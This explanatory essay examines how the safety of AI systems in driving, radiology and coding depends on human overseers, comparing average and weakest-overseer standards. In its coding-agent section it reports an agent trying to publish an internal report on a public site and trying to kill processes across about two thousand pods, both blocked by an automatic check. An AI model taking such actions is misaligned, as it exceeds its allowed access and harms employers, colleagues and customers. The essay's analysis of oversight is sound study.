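# Judging an AI system's safety when it depends on its human overseers

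## What it means for an AI system's safety to depend on its overseers

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Companies and regulators rely on it when an AI is useful but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To address the risks that remain after technical safeguards, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

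The safety of an AI system that needs oversight depends on its overseers, the people whose job is to notice and correct its errors while it is in use. A car that sometimes drifts toward the barrier while steering itself is a nuisance to a driver with both hands on the wheel, but the same car may kill a driver who is reading a message. Anyone deciding whether the car is safe enough to sell therefore has to make some assumption about how attentive its drivers will be. Attention varies a good deal from driver to driver, and it also changes between the first hour of a journey and the fourth.

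### Three systems that need watching

Driving is the most familiar case. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, explains what the human must do at each level. At Level 0 the human does everything, and at Level 1 the car helps with one part of the task, such as keeping its distance from the car ahead. At Level 2 the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist are examples. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, with a human standing by in case it signals for help. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no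 driver within a limited area or set of conditions. Level 5, driving anywhere without a human, does not exist yet.

Safety depends most heavily on supervision at Level 2, because the car does most of the moment-to-moment work while the driver remains responsible for all of it. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart for the general reader, tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features." The driver has to notice when the car is about to do the wrong thing, such as not slowing for stopped traffic, and has little time to do so, since a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 100 feet every second. If the driver fails, this endangers the driver, the passengers and others on the road, most of whom did not choose that risk. Mueller lists several federal investigations of fatal crashes that involved misuse of these systems.

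In radiology, the AI reads a medical image and the radiologist checks its reading. Some products mark suspicious regions, and others write the whole report. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes software that drafts a report on a chest X-ray. A radiologist pastes the draft into the hospital's system and edits it, and a senior physician reviews and signs the result. The radiologist must notice if the draft omits a disease or reports one the patient does not have. A mistake can harm the patient, who is usually not in the room. A missed cancer may not be found until the next examination, which can be a year or two away.

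Nothing on an X-ray forces the radiologist to hurry, but radiologists do read fast, and faster with AI. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* found that the median time to report a chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds when the AI supplied a draft, and to 12 seconds for normal films. Part of that saving is presumably typing, so it does not prove that anyone looked less carefully. Mammograms are a cleaner case, since reading them in a screening programme involves little writing. Radiologists spend 30 to 60 seconds on each one according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the median was 16 seconds for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified.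 If the AI has wrongly tagged a cancer as normal, those 16 seconds are when the radiologist has to find it. (Normal images are also easier to read, which must explain some of the gap.)

The newest of the three cases is the coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes software and runs commands on a developer's machine. Before a risky step, the agent may ask for the developer's approval with a permission prompt. The developer must notice when the command would destroy something, leak something or grant too much access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from the company's own use of its agent, all of which an automatic check blocked. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the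 small groups of containers in which a computing cluster runs its programs. When a developer approves a harmful command, the victims are the developer's employer, colleagues whose work disappears, and customers whose data gets out.

When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, it waits for the answer, so the developer can take as long as they like. But dozens or hundreds of these prompts arrive each day, in the middle of other work, and Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are surely harmless. Since August 2026, the automatic check has replaced most prompts by default on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Developers still oversee the agent later, when they decide whether to accept its finished pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to the code).

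These jobs differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. The car keeps going, whereas the agent stops at an unanswered prompt and an unsigned report stays in the hospital's system. In the usual terms, which Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) use in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a human "on the loop" can correct a process that would otherwise continue, and a human "in the loop" has to act before there is any output. Requiring approval protects well against an overseer who has fallen asleep but does little against one who clicks yes out of habit. Faas and colleagues even say that routine approval supplies no oversight at all.

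### Error rate, miss rate and harm rate

An AI system's error rate is how often it does something that will cause harm unless someone stops it. An overseer's catch rate is the share of those errors they stop, and the miss rate is the share that gets through. Catching an error means stopping it, not just noticing it. Mueller cites studies in which drivers who trusted the automation too much saw the hazard and still did not intervene, which counts as a miss.

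The harm rate is how often a harmful error gets past the overseer. For one overseer,

harm rate = error rate × miss rate.

The overseer population is everyone who oversees a given system in use, weighted by how much of its activity each of them oversees. A driver who covers 30,000 miles a year with the feature switched on counts ten times as much as one who covers 3,000. If *e* is the error rate, and overseer number *i* handles a share *w*ᵢ of the activity and has a miss rate *m*ᵢ, then the average harm rate is

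*e* × (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ).

The formula assumes everybody faces the same error rate, *e*. If the careless drivers also use the feature on the hardest roads, each driver needs a separate *e*, and the average is worse. The formula also treats all harmful errors as equally bad and leaves out the harm overseers do when they overrule an AI that was right.

Testing the AI alone measures only its error rate, *e*. If *e* is 1 in 1,000, the harm rate could be anywhere from zero, if overseers catch every error, to 1 in 1,000, if they catch none. A developer cannot find the harm rate by multiplying *e* by a typical human miss rate, because the miss rate depends partly on the AI. It depends on how rare the errors are, how plausible they look, how much warning they give, and whether people tend to make the same errors themselves. If a new version of the AI makes half as many errors, but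 its overseers miss twice as large a share of them because they have less to catch, every test of the AI alone will show a large improvement even though the harm rate is unchanged.

Official categories don't show whether a system is actually being supervised. A level in the SAE scheme describes the role that the system's designers expect the driver to play, whatever the driver actually does. The document explicitly states that someone who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the driver's role. "Level 2" therefore means that the car needs supervision, whether or not it gets any.

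### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are not good at watching for occasional signals, which makes it matter more that an AI system's safety depends on its overseer. Norman Mackworth sat people in front of a clock-like dial and asked them to report the occasional moments when its pointer made a double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed from his first report in 1948. Detection declined with time on the task, and the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers may grow less able to tell a signal from the background, may grow more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or may have stretches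 when they aren't looking.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants, power stations and aircraft in which designers had automated what they could and left the rest to a human operator. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so the operator cannot do the monitoring that the design requires. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who returns to the controls because of an alarm has had no such preparation and is likely to face an abnormal situation. Bainbridge thought that failures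 that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

People miss more the longer they watch, and they also miss more of what they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread these over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The radiologists also knew that the later session was a study, but people would presumably try harder for patients they believed were real, so the result is hard to explain by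 effort.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, point to similar findings for airport baggage screeners and drivers watching for hazards. They also list remedies that failed in the laboratory, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. None of this work studied the errors of AI systems, but the harmful errors of a good AI system are also rare targets, and they become rarer as the system improves.

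Trust can also weaken oversight, because people tend to check an automated system less when it usually works. This is called automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effects. In the study, 40 subjects flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some subjects and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the subjects with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well regardless of the routine's reliability.

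That last result seems slightly at odds with Mackworth's, since his watchers had nothing else to do and still got worse. This may be because the sessions in the flight experiment lasted only 30 minutes, which is about when the decline he found becomes robust. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, links complacency to handling several tasks at once, and reports that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

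Automation bias is a related fault, in which the overseer follows the machine's recommendation even though other evidence points against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had simulated the suggestions and made some of them wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated about 20% of the mammograms correctly, compared with about 80% otherwise. Very experienced readers did much better but still fell from about 82% to 46%.

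With coding agents, it is hard to say which of these mechanisms is at work, and probably several are. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one permission prompt contained a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in the session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. Either fatigue or a growing expectation that every command is safe would produce that pattern.

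### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An AI system makes 1 harmful error per 1,000 actions. Of its overseers, 90% are careful and miss 5% of the errors, and the other 10% are weak and miss 80%. Each overseer oversees the same number of actions. People doing the same work without the AI cause harm 0.2 times per 1,000 actions. The counts below are for a million actions.

| | Actions | AI's harmful errors | Errors that get through | Harm rate per 1,000 actions |
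|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful overseers (90%) | 900,000 | 900 | 45 | 0.05 |
| Weak overseers (10%) | 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Whole population | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 0.125 |
| People without the AI | 1,000,000 | none | 200 | 0.2 |

With an average miss rate of 12.5%, the system causes 0.125 harms per 1,000 actions, compared with 0.2 for people working unaided. A society that adopts it suffers 75 fewer harms per million actions. But the weak tenth of the overseers lets through 80 of the 125 harmful errors that remain per million actions, or 64% of the harm. Under those overseers, the system causes harm at four times the unaided rate. That makes anyone who shares a road or a hospital with them worse off, provided they would have done the work about as well as other people without the system. If they are also the people who do worst unaided, the AI might still be an improvement on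 them.

The average harm rate also depends on who the overseers are. If weak overseers grew to 20% of the population, as could happen when a product spreads beyond its first users, the average would reach 0.2 and the benefit would disappear, even though the AI hadn't changed.

### Three standards

Two people can accept every number in that table and still disagree about whether to release the system, because they would allow the AI different numbers of errors at the same miss rates. The average standard requires a low enough harm rate averaged over the overseer population, which here allows the AI up to 1.6 harmful errors per 1,000 actions. The weakest-overseer standard requires a low enough harm rate under the weakest overseers one can reasonably foresee, which lowers the limit to 0.25. A third standard, which draws support from *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*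 (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024), requires the system to be safe enough without counting on the overseer's attention at all, so the AI and its automatic safeguards may together let through no more than 0.2.

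## The case for judging by the average result across overseers

The number of harms a system causes is its average harm rate multiplied by the number of actions it takes. The system in the worked example causes 75 fewer harms per million actions than people working without it. If it would have handled 100 million actions a year, a regulator who rejected it because a tenth of its overseers are weak would accept 7,500 extra harms a year. The main argument for the average standard is that choosing any other standard leads to more total harm in at least some cases.

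The average also describes the risk to a person who doesn't know which overseer they will get. Suppose a hospital gives each X-ray to whichever radiologist is free. A patient's chance of getting a particular radiologist is then that radiologist's share of the work, so the patient's chance of harm is the average across radiologists, weighted by those shares. A patient who knew that one radiologist in ten was weak, but not which one, would still have good reason to want an AI that lowers that average.

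The rate of 0.2 harms per 1,000 actions for people working without AI is an average over good and bad workers, so it makes sense to compare it with an average across overseers. Carmakers compare averages when they publish crash rates with and without driver assistance, and Anthropic does too when it measures its coding agent's safeguards against an "average user".

### The cost of rejecting a useful system

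Companies that want faster approval rely on this argument. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to relax its rules for several types of radiology AI. Under its proposal, a manufacturer that already had clearance for one product could have sold others without prior review, subject to conditions such as monitoring them in use. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033, and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It blames regulation for keeping this share much lower than in other countries. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Harrison.ai has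 a commercial interest in the rules, as does the Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers.

When an approved AI hides a tumour, the patient can be identified and may sue. When a regulator rejects an AI that would have found a tumour, nobody can tell which patient it would have helped. Officials therefore have more reason to fear wrongly approving an AI than wrongly rejecting one. Adding up the harm from both mistakes corrects for that imbalance.

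But a regulator can count rejection as a loss only if it knows that the system helps on average. A shortage of radiologists makes a useful tool more valuable, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is useful. The FDA refused the petition in April 2026, and Carey reports some of its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one category of device, the agency had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers had already won clearance for similar products. The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily detect changes that make the software less safe. A radiologist may not learn a patient's true condition until after the AI has contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

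Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency concluded it had no legal power to grant the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had noted in its comments that prospective trials of AI devices, which follow new patients as they receive care, are still relatively scarce. Regulators therefore rely heavily on laboratory studies to find the average result across overseers.

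### How a reader study measures the average

The usual method is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which a group of clinicians ("readers") interpret a set of patients' images ("cases") with and without the AI. The investigators already know which patients had the disease, for example from biopsies or later examinations. In the simplest version, every reader reads every case both ways. Readers use the AI for half the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second, which is held several weeks later so that they forget the images.

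For each case, a reader typically decides whether to call the patient back and scores how suspicious the image looks. The decisions are used to calculate the reader's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients they call back, and specificity, the share of healthy patients they don't. The scores are used to calculate the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the reader scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. A reader who guesses has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect reader has 1.

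The investigators then subtract each reader's AUC without the AI from the same reader's AUC with it, and average the differences:

average gain = (1/*R*) × [(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + (*A*₂ − *B*₂) + … + (*A*ᵣ − *B*ᵣ)],

where *R* is the number of readers, *A* is a reader's AUC with the AI and *B* is the same reader's AUC without it. Say three readers go from 0.80 to 0.86, from 0.85 to 0.88 and from 0.90 to 0.87. Their gains are 0.06, 0.03 and −0.03, and the average gain is 0.02.

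A different set of readers or cases would have given a different answer, and the uncertainty has to include both. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, a set of slides from a scientist at the FDA, gives the variance of the average gain as a sum of seven terms. With *N*₀ healthy cases, *N*₁ diseased cases and *R* readers, it is

*V*₀/*N*₀ + *V*₁/*N*₁ + *V*₀₁/(*N*₀*N*₁) + *V*ᵣ/*R* + *V*₀ᵣ/(*N*₀*R*) + *V*₁ᵣ/(*N*₁*R*) + *V*₀₁ᵣ/(*N*₀*N*₁*R*).

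The three terms without an *R* come from the cases, since the AI helps more on some images than on others. *V*ᵣ/*R* comes from the readers. Because the formula concerns a difference, *V*ᵣ measures how much the AI's benefit varies from reader to reader, rather than how much their skill varies. The last three terms come from particular readers doing unusually well or badly on particular cases because of their training or what they have seen before.

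Adding cases shrinks every term except *V*ᵣ/*R*, so even with a million images, a study with five readers would still have the uncertainty that comes from sampling only five people. Adding readers also has limits, because readers tend to agree about the same image and later readings add little. Investigators can get around this by splitting the readers into groups and giving each group its own cases. In Gallas's example with 20 readers, using four groups gives a standard error of 0.023 from 3,480 readings, whereas having every reader read every case gives 0.041 from 8,700.

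When statisticians say that a result "generalizes to the population of readers", they mean that the analysis includes the reader terms. The calculation treats the readers in the study as a random sample of everyone who will use the product. If they are, the confidence interval shows how far the average might be off because of who happened to be in the sample. If the investigators recruited only enthusiasts, the interval will be centred on the average for enthusiasts, and recruiting more of them will not correct this.

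Even with a random sample of readers, a study's average differs slightly from the one this standard requires, because the study counts every reader equally and the standard weights them by workload. If the busiest radiologists gain least from the AI, the average gain per patient is smaller than the average gain per radiologist. Investigators can correct for this if they know how many images each radiologist reads in practice.

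### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is guidance on testing software that marks suspicious regions on medical images. It dates from 2012, and the September 2022 edition appears to be current. The FDA recommends the multi-reader multi-case method and says the most relevant comparison is generally with clinicians reading without the device. It suggests an AUC or a similar summary in the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity reported alongside. The manufacturer should justify the number of readers, choose readers who represent the intended users, and give confidence intervals that account for variation among both readers and cases.

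Sensitivity and specificity matter because harm depends on what the reader decides. A reader's AUC can rise while they miss more cancers, if the AI helps them rank the images better but makes them more reluctant to call patients back.

The guidance isn't binding, but it accompanies a binding regulation that requires manufacturers of medical image analyzers to show that the device improves reader performance in the intended population when used according to its instructions. The FDA recommends showing this with a result averaged over readers, so the United States already applies something close to the average standard to these products. The FDA doesn't recommend any minimum result for individual readers, and its examples of how to break down the results concern the lesion, the scanner and the patient's other diseases.

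In January 2025, the FDA published a broader draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It describes reader studies as the usual main test for AI that helps clinicians interpret images, and refers manufacturers to the earlier guidance for details. It goes further than that guidance on differences between users, warning that a good overall result can hide poor results in some subgroups. Its list of subgroups to analyse includes the skill level of the user "when relevant". Manufacturers who make no specific claim about a subgroup don't need enough data for a statistically significant result in it, so a bad result among less skilled readers might come from very few people. The draft is not yet final, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

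The method may change for newer products. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which could include software that drafts whole reports. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering a competency test loosely inspired by how clinicians earn credentials. A test of the AI alone would leave out the readers.

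### What an average conceals

In an invented example, an AI raises readers' AUC by 0.02 on average, and the true gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. A gain of zero is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the mean, so about 25% of readers do worse with the AI. Those readers lose about 0.018 on average, while the rest gain about 0.033.

The average alone isn't enough to tell how many readers would get worse. With the same average gain, about 2% would get worse if the standard deviation were 0.01, and 37% if it were 0.06.

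A confidence interval for the average gain doesn't show that some readers get worse, either. With 20 readers and so many cases that only variation among readers matters, a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a standard error of about 0.007, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.006 to 0.034. A manufacturer could correctly report a statistically significant improvement, and a hospital might easily conclude that nearly all its radiologists would benefit. With 2,000 readers, the interval would be ten times narrower, but a quarter of readers would still get worse.

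Defenders of the average standard can accept all of this. If the readers have equal workloads and a point of AUC is worth the same to patients whoever loses it, the 0.02 average already includes the losses in the bottom quarter. The readers who get worse are also not necessarily dangerous. A reader who falls from 0.95 to 0.93 is still better than one who rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The example shows that an AI can make some overseers worse, but not whether its weakest overseers are safe.

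It is also hard to tell which radiologists get worse. Gallas's rule of thumb is that estimating one radiologist's performance takes at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases. If a radiologist's true sensitivity is 80%, an estimate from 20 diseased cases has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which would obscure most plausible gains from an AI. In a small study, many radiologists will appear to get worse by chance even if the AI helps everyone equally, so measured differences between them should be interpreted cautiously. The errors in individual results largely cancel in the average. This is a practical reason to judge by the average, but it doesn't show that the average is the right standard.

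### Objections and replies

Patients usually don't choose their radiologist, and pedestrians don't choose who drives past them. Those who get a weak overseer may take little comfort in knowing that others are safer. But nobody chose the 200 harms per million that happen without the AI either, so rejecting the system would impose more harm on people who also had no say.

I think that reply is convincing when chance decides who gets which overseer, and much less so otherwise.

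A pedestrian who crosses a city meets hundreds of drivers and faces something near the average risk. But a child whose parent reads messages at the wheel faces that parent's miss rate every day, and a town with one radiologist depends on that radiologist. A lower average may bring no benefit to that child or that town. Defenders of the average can answer that the gains to everyone else outweigh this, or that someone should deal with the weak overseers directly, for instance by giving that town a second reader, while other places keep the AI. The second answer seems clearly better, but it requires knowing who the weak overseers are.

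Another objection is that the overseers in a study may not resemble the people who will use the product. Suppose only 2% of the study's overseers in the worked example are weak, because weak ones seldom volunteer. The study would find 0.065 harms per 1,000 actions, about half the true figure of 0.125. It would still find 0.065 even if weak overseers were common enough among users to erase the benefit.

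There are good reasons to expect an error in this direction. The FDA recommends training the readers in a study, and the regulation concerns devices used according to their instructions, so the readers are likely to be more careful than some users. They also know that their answers won't affect any patient, which the FDA lists as a possible source of bias. The FDA also warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent the wider population. Even willing readers are hard to find. In a mammography study that Gallas describes, the investigators filled 100 reader places, 20 in each of five parts, with 42 people by letting them take part more than once.

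That study also shows that an average from the laboratory may not match one from practice. A trial of 42,760 women had compared digital mammography with film, and among women with dense breasts it found an AUC of 0.78 for digital and 0.68 for film. The laboratory study used images of 716 women from the same trial and found no difference between the two. Changing the proportion of cancers in the laboratory didn't restore the difference, although readers called more patients back when cancers were more common. Neither technology was an AI, and the reason for the discrepancy isn't clear from Gallas's slides, but the missing difference of 0.10 is large compared with the gains at issue here.

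Defenders can reply that a better sample would fix this problem. Manufacturers could recruit readers at random from the hospitals that will buy the product, weight them by workload, and check the result again after release. That is right, but it also means that a favourable average from a study of trained volunteers is weaker evidence than its confidence interval suggests.

Finally, doing better than no AI may be too easy a test if a better-designed system is possible. In the worked example, if a clearer display cut the weak overseers' miss rate from 80% to 35%, the average would fall from 0.125 to 0.08 harms per 1,000 actions. A manufacturer that only has to beat the no-AI rate of 0.2 has no regulatory reason to build that display.

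However, the average standard also allows comparisons with something other than no AI. The FDA also accepts comparisons with an earlier device, or with two clinicians reading the same images, and a regulator could demand that a new system match the best one on the market. The decision is harder when the better system doesn't exist yet. If the improved display would take a year to develop, rejecting the current system in the meantime would result in 75 more harms per million actions during that year. Accepting it could remove the pressure to improve, and each year without the better display would result in 45 more harms per million actions than with it. On these numbers, accepting the current system is better unless doing so delays the improved one by more than about 20 months.

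## The case for judging by the weakest foreseeable overseers

The system in the worked example passes the average standard but fails the weakest-overseer standard. Anyone who prefers the weakest-overseer standard has to explain why a regulator should give up a reduction of 75 harms per million actions because of what happens in a tenth of cases.

Supporters of this standard might start by pointing out that harm is concentrated under weak overseers. Halving the weak overseers' miss rate would prevent 40 harms per million actions. Halving the careful overseers' miss rate would prevent only about 22, although they do nine times as much of the work. An AI that behaved worse under weak overseers would widen the gap. This is a good reason to measure the weak overseers separately, but it doesn't show that the average standard is wrong, because a maker who wanted to lower the average would also start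 with the weak overseers.

A better argument is that third parties don't choose their overseer. A driver who turns on automated steering and looks at a phone gets some convenience in return for the risk, but a pedestrian gets none. Someone put at risk by a weak overseer can object that the system makes them four times less safe so that other people can be safer. That objection is hard to dismiss if a policy has to be justifiable to each person it affects, and not just to everyone taken together.

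However, the strength of this argument depends on what the weak overseers would do without the AI. In one scenario, they would cause 0.2 harms per 1,000 actions, like everyone else. In another, they would cause 1.1 and the careful overseers 0.1, which gives the same average of 0.2. The table shows harms per million actions.

| Who uses the AI | Weak tenth would cause 0.2 unaided | Weak tenth would cause 1.1 unaided |
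|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 200 |
| Everyone | 125 | 125 |
| Careful overseers only | 65 | 155 |

In the first case, withholding the AI from weak overseers nearly halves the remaining harm. In the second, it adds 30 harms per million actions, because those people cause even more harm without the AI. Withholding it reduces harm only if their unaided harm rate is below 0.8, their rate with the AI. A fixed limit of 0.2 would reject the system in both cases, so a sensible version of this standard would compare weak overseers with the same people working unaided. Automation complacency is a reason to expect some of them to be more careful without the AI.

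Supporters can also point out that makers can foresee inattention and design for it. A maker chooses how the system warns people, where they can switch it on, and what happens if they keep ignoring the warnings. Those choices matter most for weak overseers, since careful ones catch most errors anyway. Average harm also falls when fewer of the overseers are weak, so a regulator who looks only at the average may reward a maker for having careful customers.

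### Who counts as the weakest

"The weakest overseers" can mean the single worst person, everyone beyond some percentile, or the worst tenth taken together. People often confuse these meanings, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same system's safety.

A percentile is the harm rate that a given share of overseers don't exceed. For example, 90% of overseers, weighted by how much they oversee, have harm rates at or below the 90th percentile. The tail average is the mean harm rate among a given worst share of overseers. Banks use both measures for trading losses and call them value at risk and expected shortfall.

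The table below gives harm rates per 1,000 actions for the original example and a variant. In the variant, half of the weak tenth of overseers miss 60% of errors and the other half miss all of them, so the total harm is the same as in the original.

| Measure | All weak overseers miss 80% | Half miss 60%, half miss everything |
|---|---|---|
| Single worst overseer | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 90th percentile | 0.05 | 0.05 |
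| 95th percentile | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Average of everyone | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The single worst overseer is a poor basis for a safety standard. Any large group of overseers includes someone who catches no errors, and under that person the harm rate equals the AI's error rate. A regulator who required the AI to be safe under that person would be requiring it to be safe without oversight.

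A percentile avoids this but leaves out everyone beyond it. With a limit of 0.2, the system passes easily at the 90th percentile and fails badly at the 95th. The maker also has no reason to help anyone past the cut-off. In the variant, the 95th percentile falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which looks like progress even though half of the weak overseers have become worse.

The tail average is the best of these measures because it counts everyone in the tail, but the regulator still has to choose how large the tail is. If the tail includes everyone, this standard is the same as the average standard, and as the tail shrinks, it gets closer to judging the system by the single worst overseer. In the example, the average of the worst half is exactly 0.2, so the system passes if the tail includes half of the overseers or more and fails if it includes fewer.

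Tail averages are harder to estimate than ordinary ones because they rest on fewer people. They also tend to make the weakest overseers look worse than they are. If an investigator tests everyone briefly and picks out the worst tenth, some of those people will have done worse than they usually do. Testing the same people again would give a fairer figure.

### How car engineers state the standard

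Car engineers have a related measure called controllability, which is part of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) reviewed that standard for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*. The standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". Those people include passengers and anyone near the car, such as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way.

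Engineers sort hazards into four classes by how easily drivers can control them. C0 hazards are controllable in general. A hazard is usually classed as C1, "simply controllable", if at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, and as C2, "normally controllable", if at least 90% can. If fewer than 90% can, it is usually classed as C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable".

They combine this class with the severity of the possible harm and the exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could arise). A table then gives the level of rigour the maker must apply to prevent the hazard. The lowest is QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough, and above it are four safety levels from A to D. The maker has to work harder to prevent faults that drivers are less able to cope with, so in the terms used here, a high miss rate calls for a low error rate.

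A generous controllability rating can remove a hazard from the safety process. Van Eikema Hommes describes a driver who leaves adaptive cruise control on while exiting a highway on a tight curve. The radar may stop detecting the car in front, and the cars may collide. The hazard gets the highest severity class, but the standard's examples suggest a controllability of C0 or C1, which results in QM. With C3, the same table would give level B. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the favourable rating. The hazard's final level might still be higher, because the standard requires engineers to rate it by the worst driving situation they examine. The standard doesn't require them to rate it by the worst driver.

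Engineers can get evidence of controllability by testing people. Three European projects named RESPONSE developed a code of practice for driver assistance between 1998 and 2008, and the last, RESPONSE 3, produced the final version. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) still treats that version as the guide for Level 2 and below. In the RESPONSE 3 controllability test, about 20 ordinary drivers face the hazardous situation, and engineers commonly accept 20 successes out of 20 as support for a C2 rating.

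Cao and colleagues wrote the successor for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. It consists of 155 main questions for developers, on topics including misuse, driver monitoring and how much users vary. Developers don't have to answer yes to all of them, so it works as a checklist and doesn't set a pass mark.

### What 20 successes prove

Suppose that a share *p* of all drivers would pass the test. If engineers pick *n* drivers at random, the chance that all of them pass is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 80%, a run of 20 passes would happen only about 1% of the time, so after seeing such a run an engineer can fairly confidently rule out 80%. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen exactly 5% of the time:

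*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Drivers tested, all of whom pass | Share of drivers shown to pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Twenty passes therefore don't quite establish the 90% that C2 requires, which would take 29. Establishing C1 would take 299. As a rule of thumb, if all *n* drivers pass, the share of drivers who might still fail is at most about 3/*n*. If only 19 of 20 drivers pass, the bound drops from 86% to 78%, and a test with one failure needs 46 drivers to establish 90%.

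These figures assume a random sample of drivers who behave in the test as they would on the road. As with the volunteers in reader studies, that is doubtful for the people this standard is about, because someone who started driving for a study half an hour ago is unlikely to be asleep or reading messages. The definition of controllability adds to the difficulty because it is based on whether people are able to avoid the harm, and a driver who is looking at a phone is able to brake but may not do so.

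If each driver faces the hazard only once, the test also can't distinguish a population in which an eighth of drivers always fail from one in which every driver fails an eighth of the time. The average catch rate is 87.5% in both, and either would produce 20 straight passes about 7% of the time. The test therefore measures an average, although the C classes read like a percentile standard.

Separating the two would require testing the same driver repeatedly, which is difficult because the hazard is supposed to be a surprise and the driver will expect it after the first test. Van Eikema Hommes also notes that proper tests take a lot of time and money and need a finished design, whereas engineers assign the controllability class early in development. The usual test is still worth doing because it will often expose a hazard that a third of drivers can't handle, but it can't show that the weakest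 tenth are safe.

### The Benavides case

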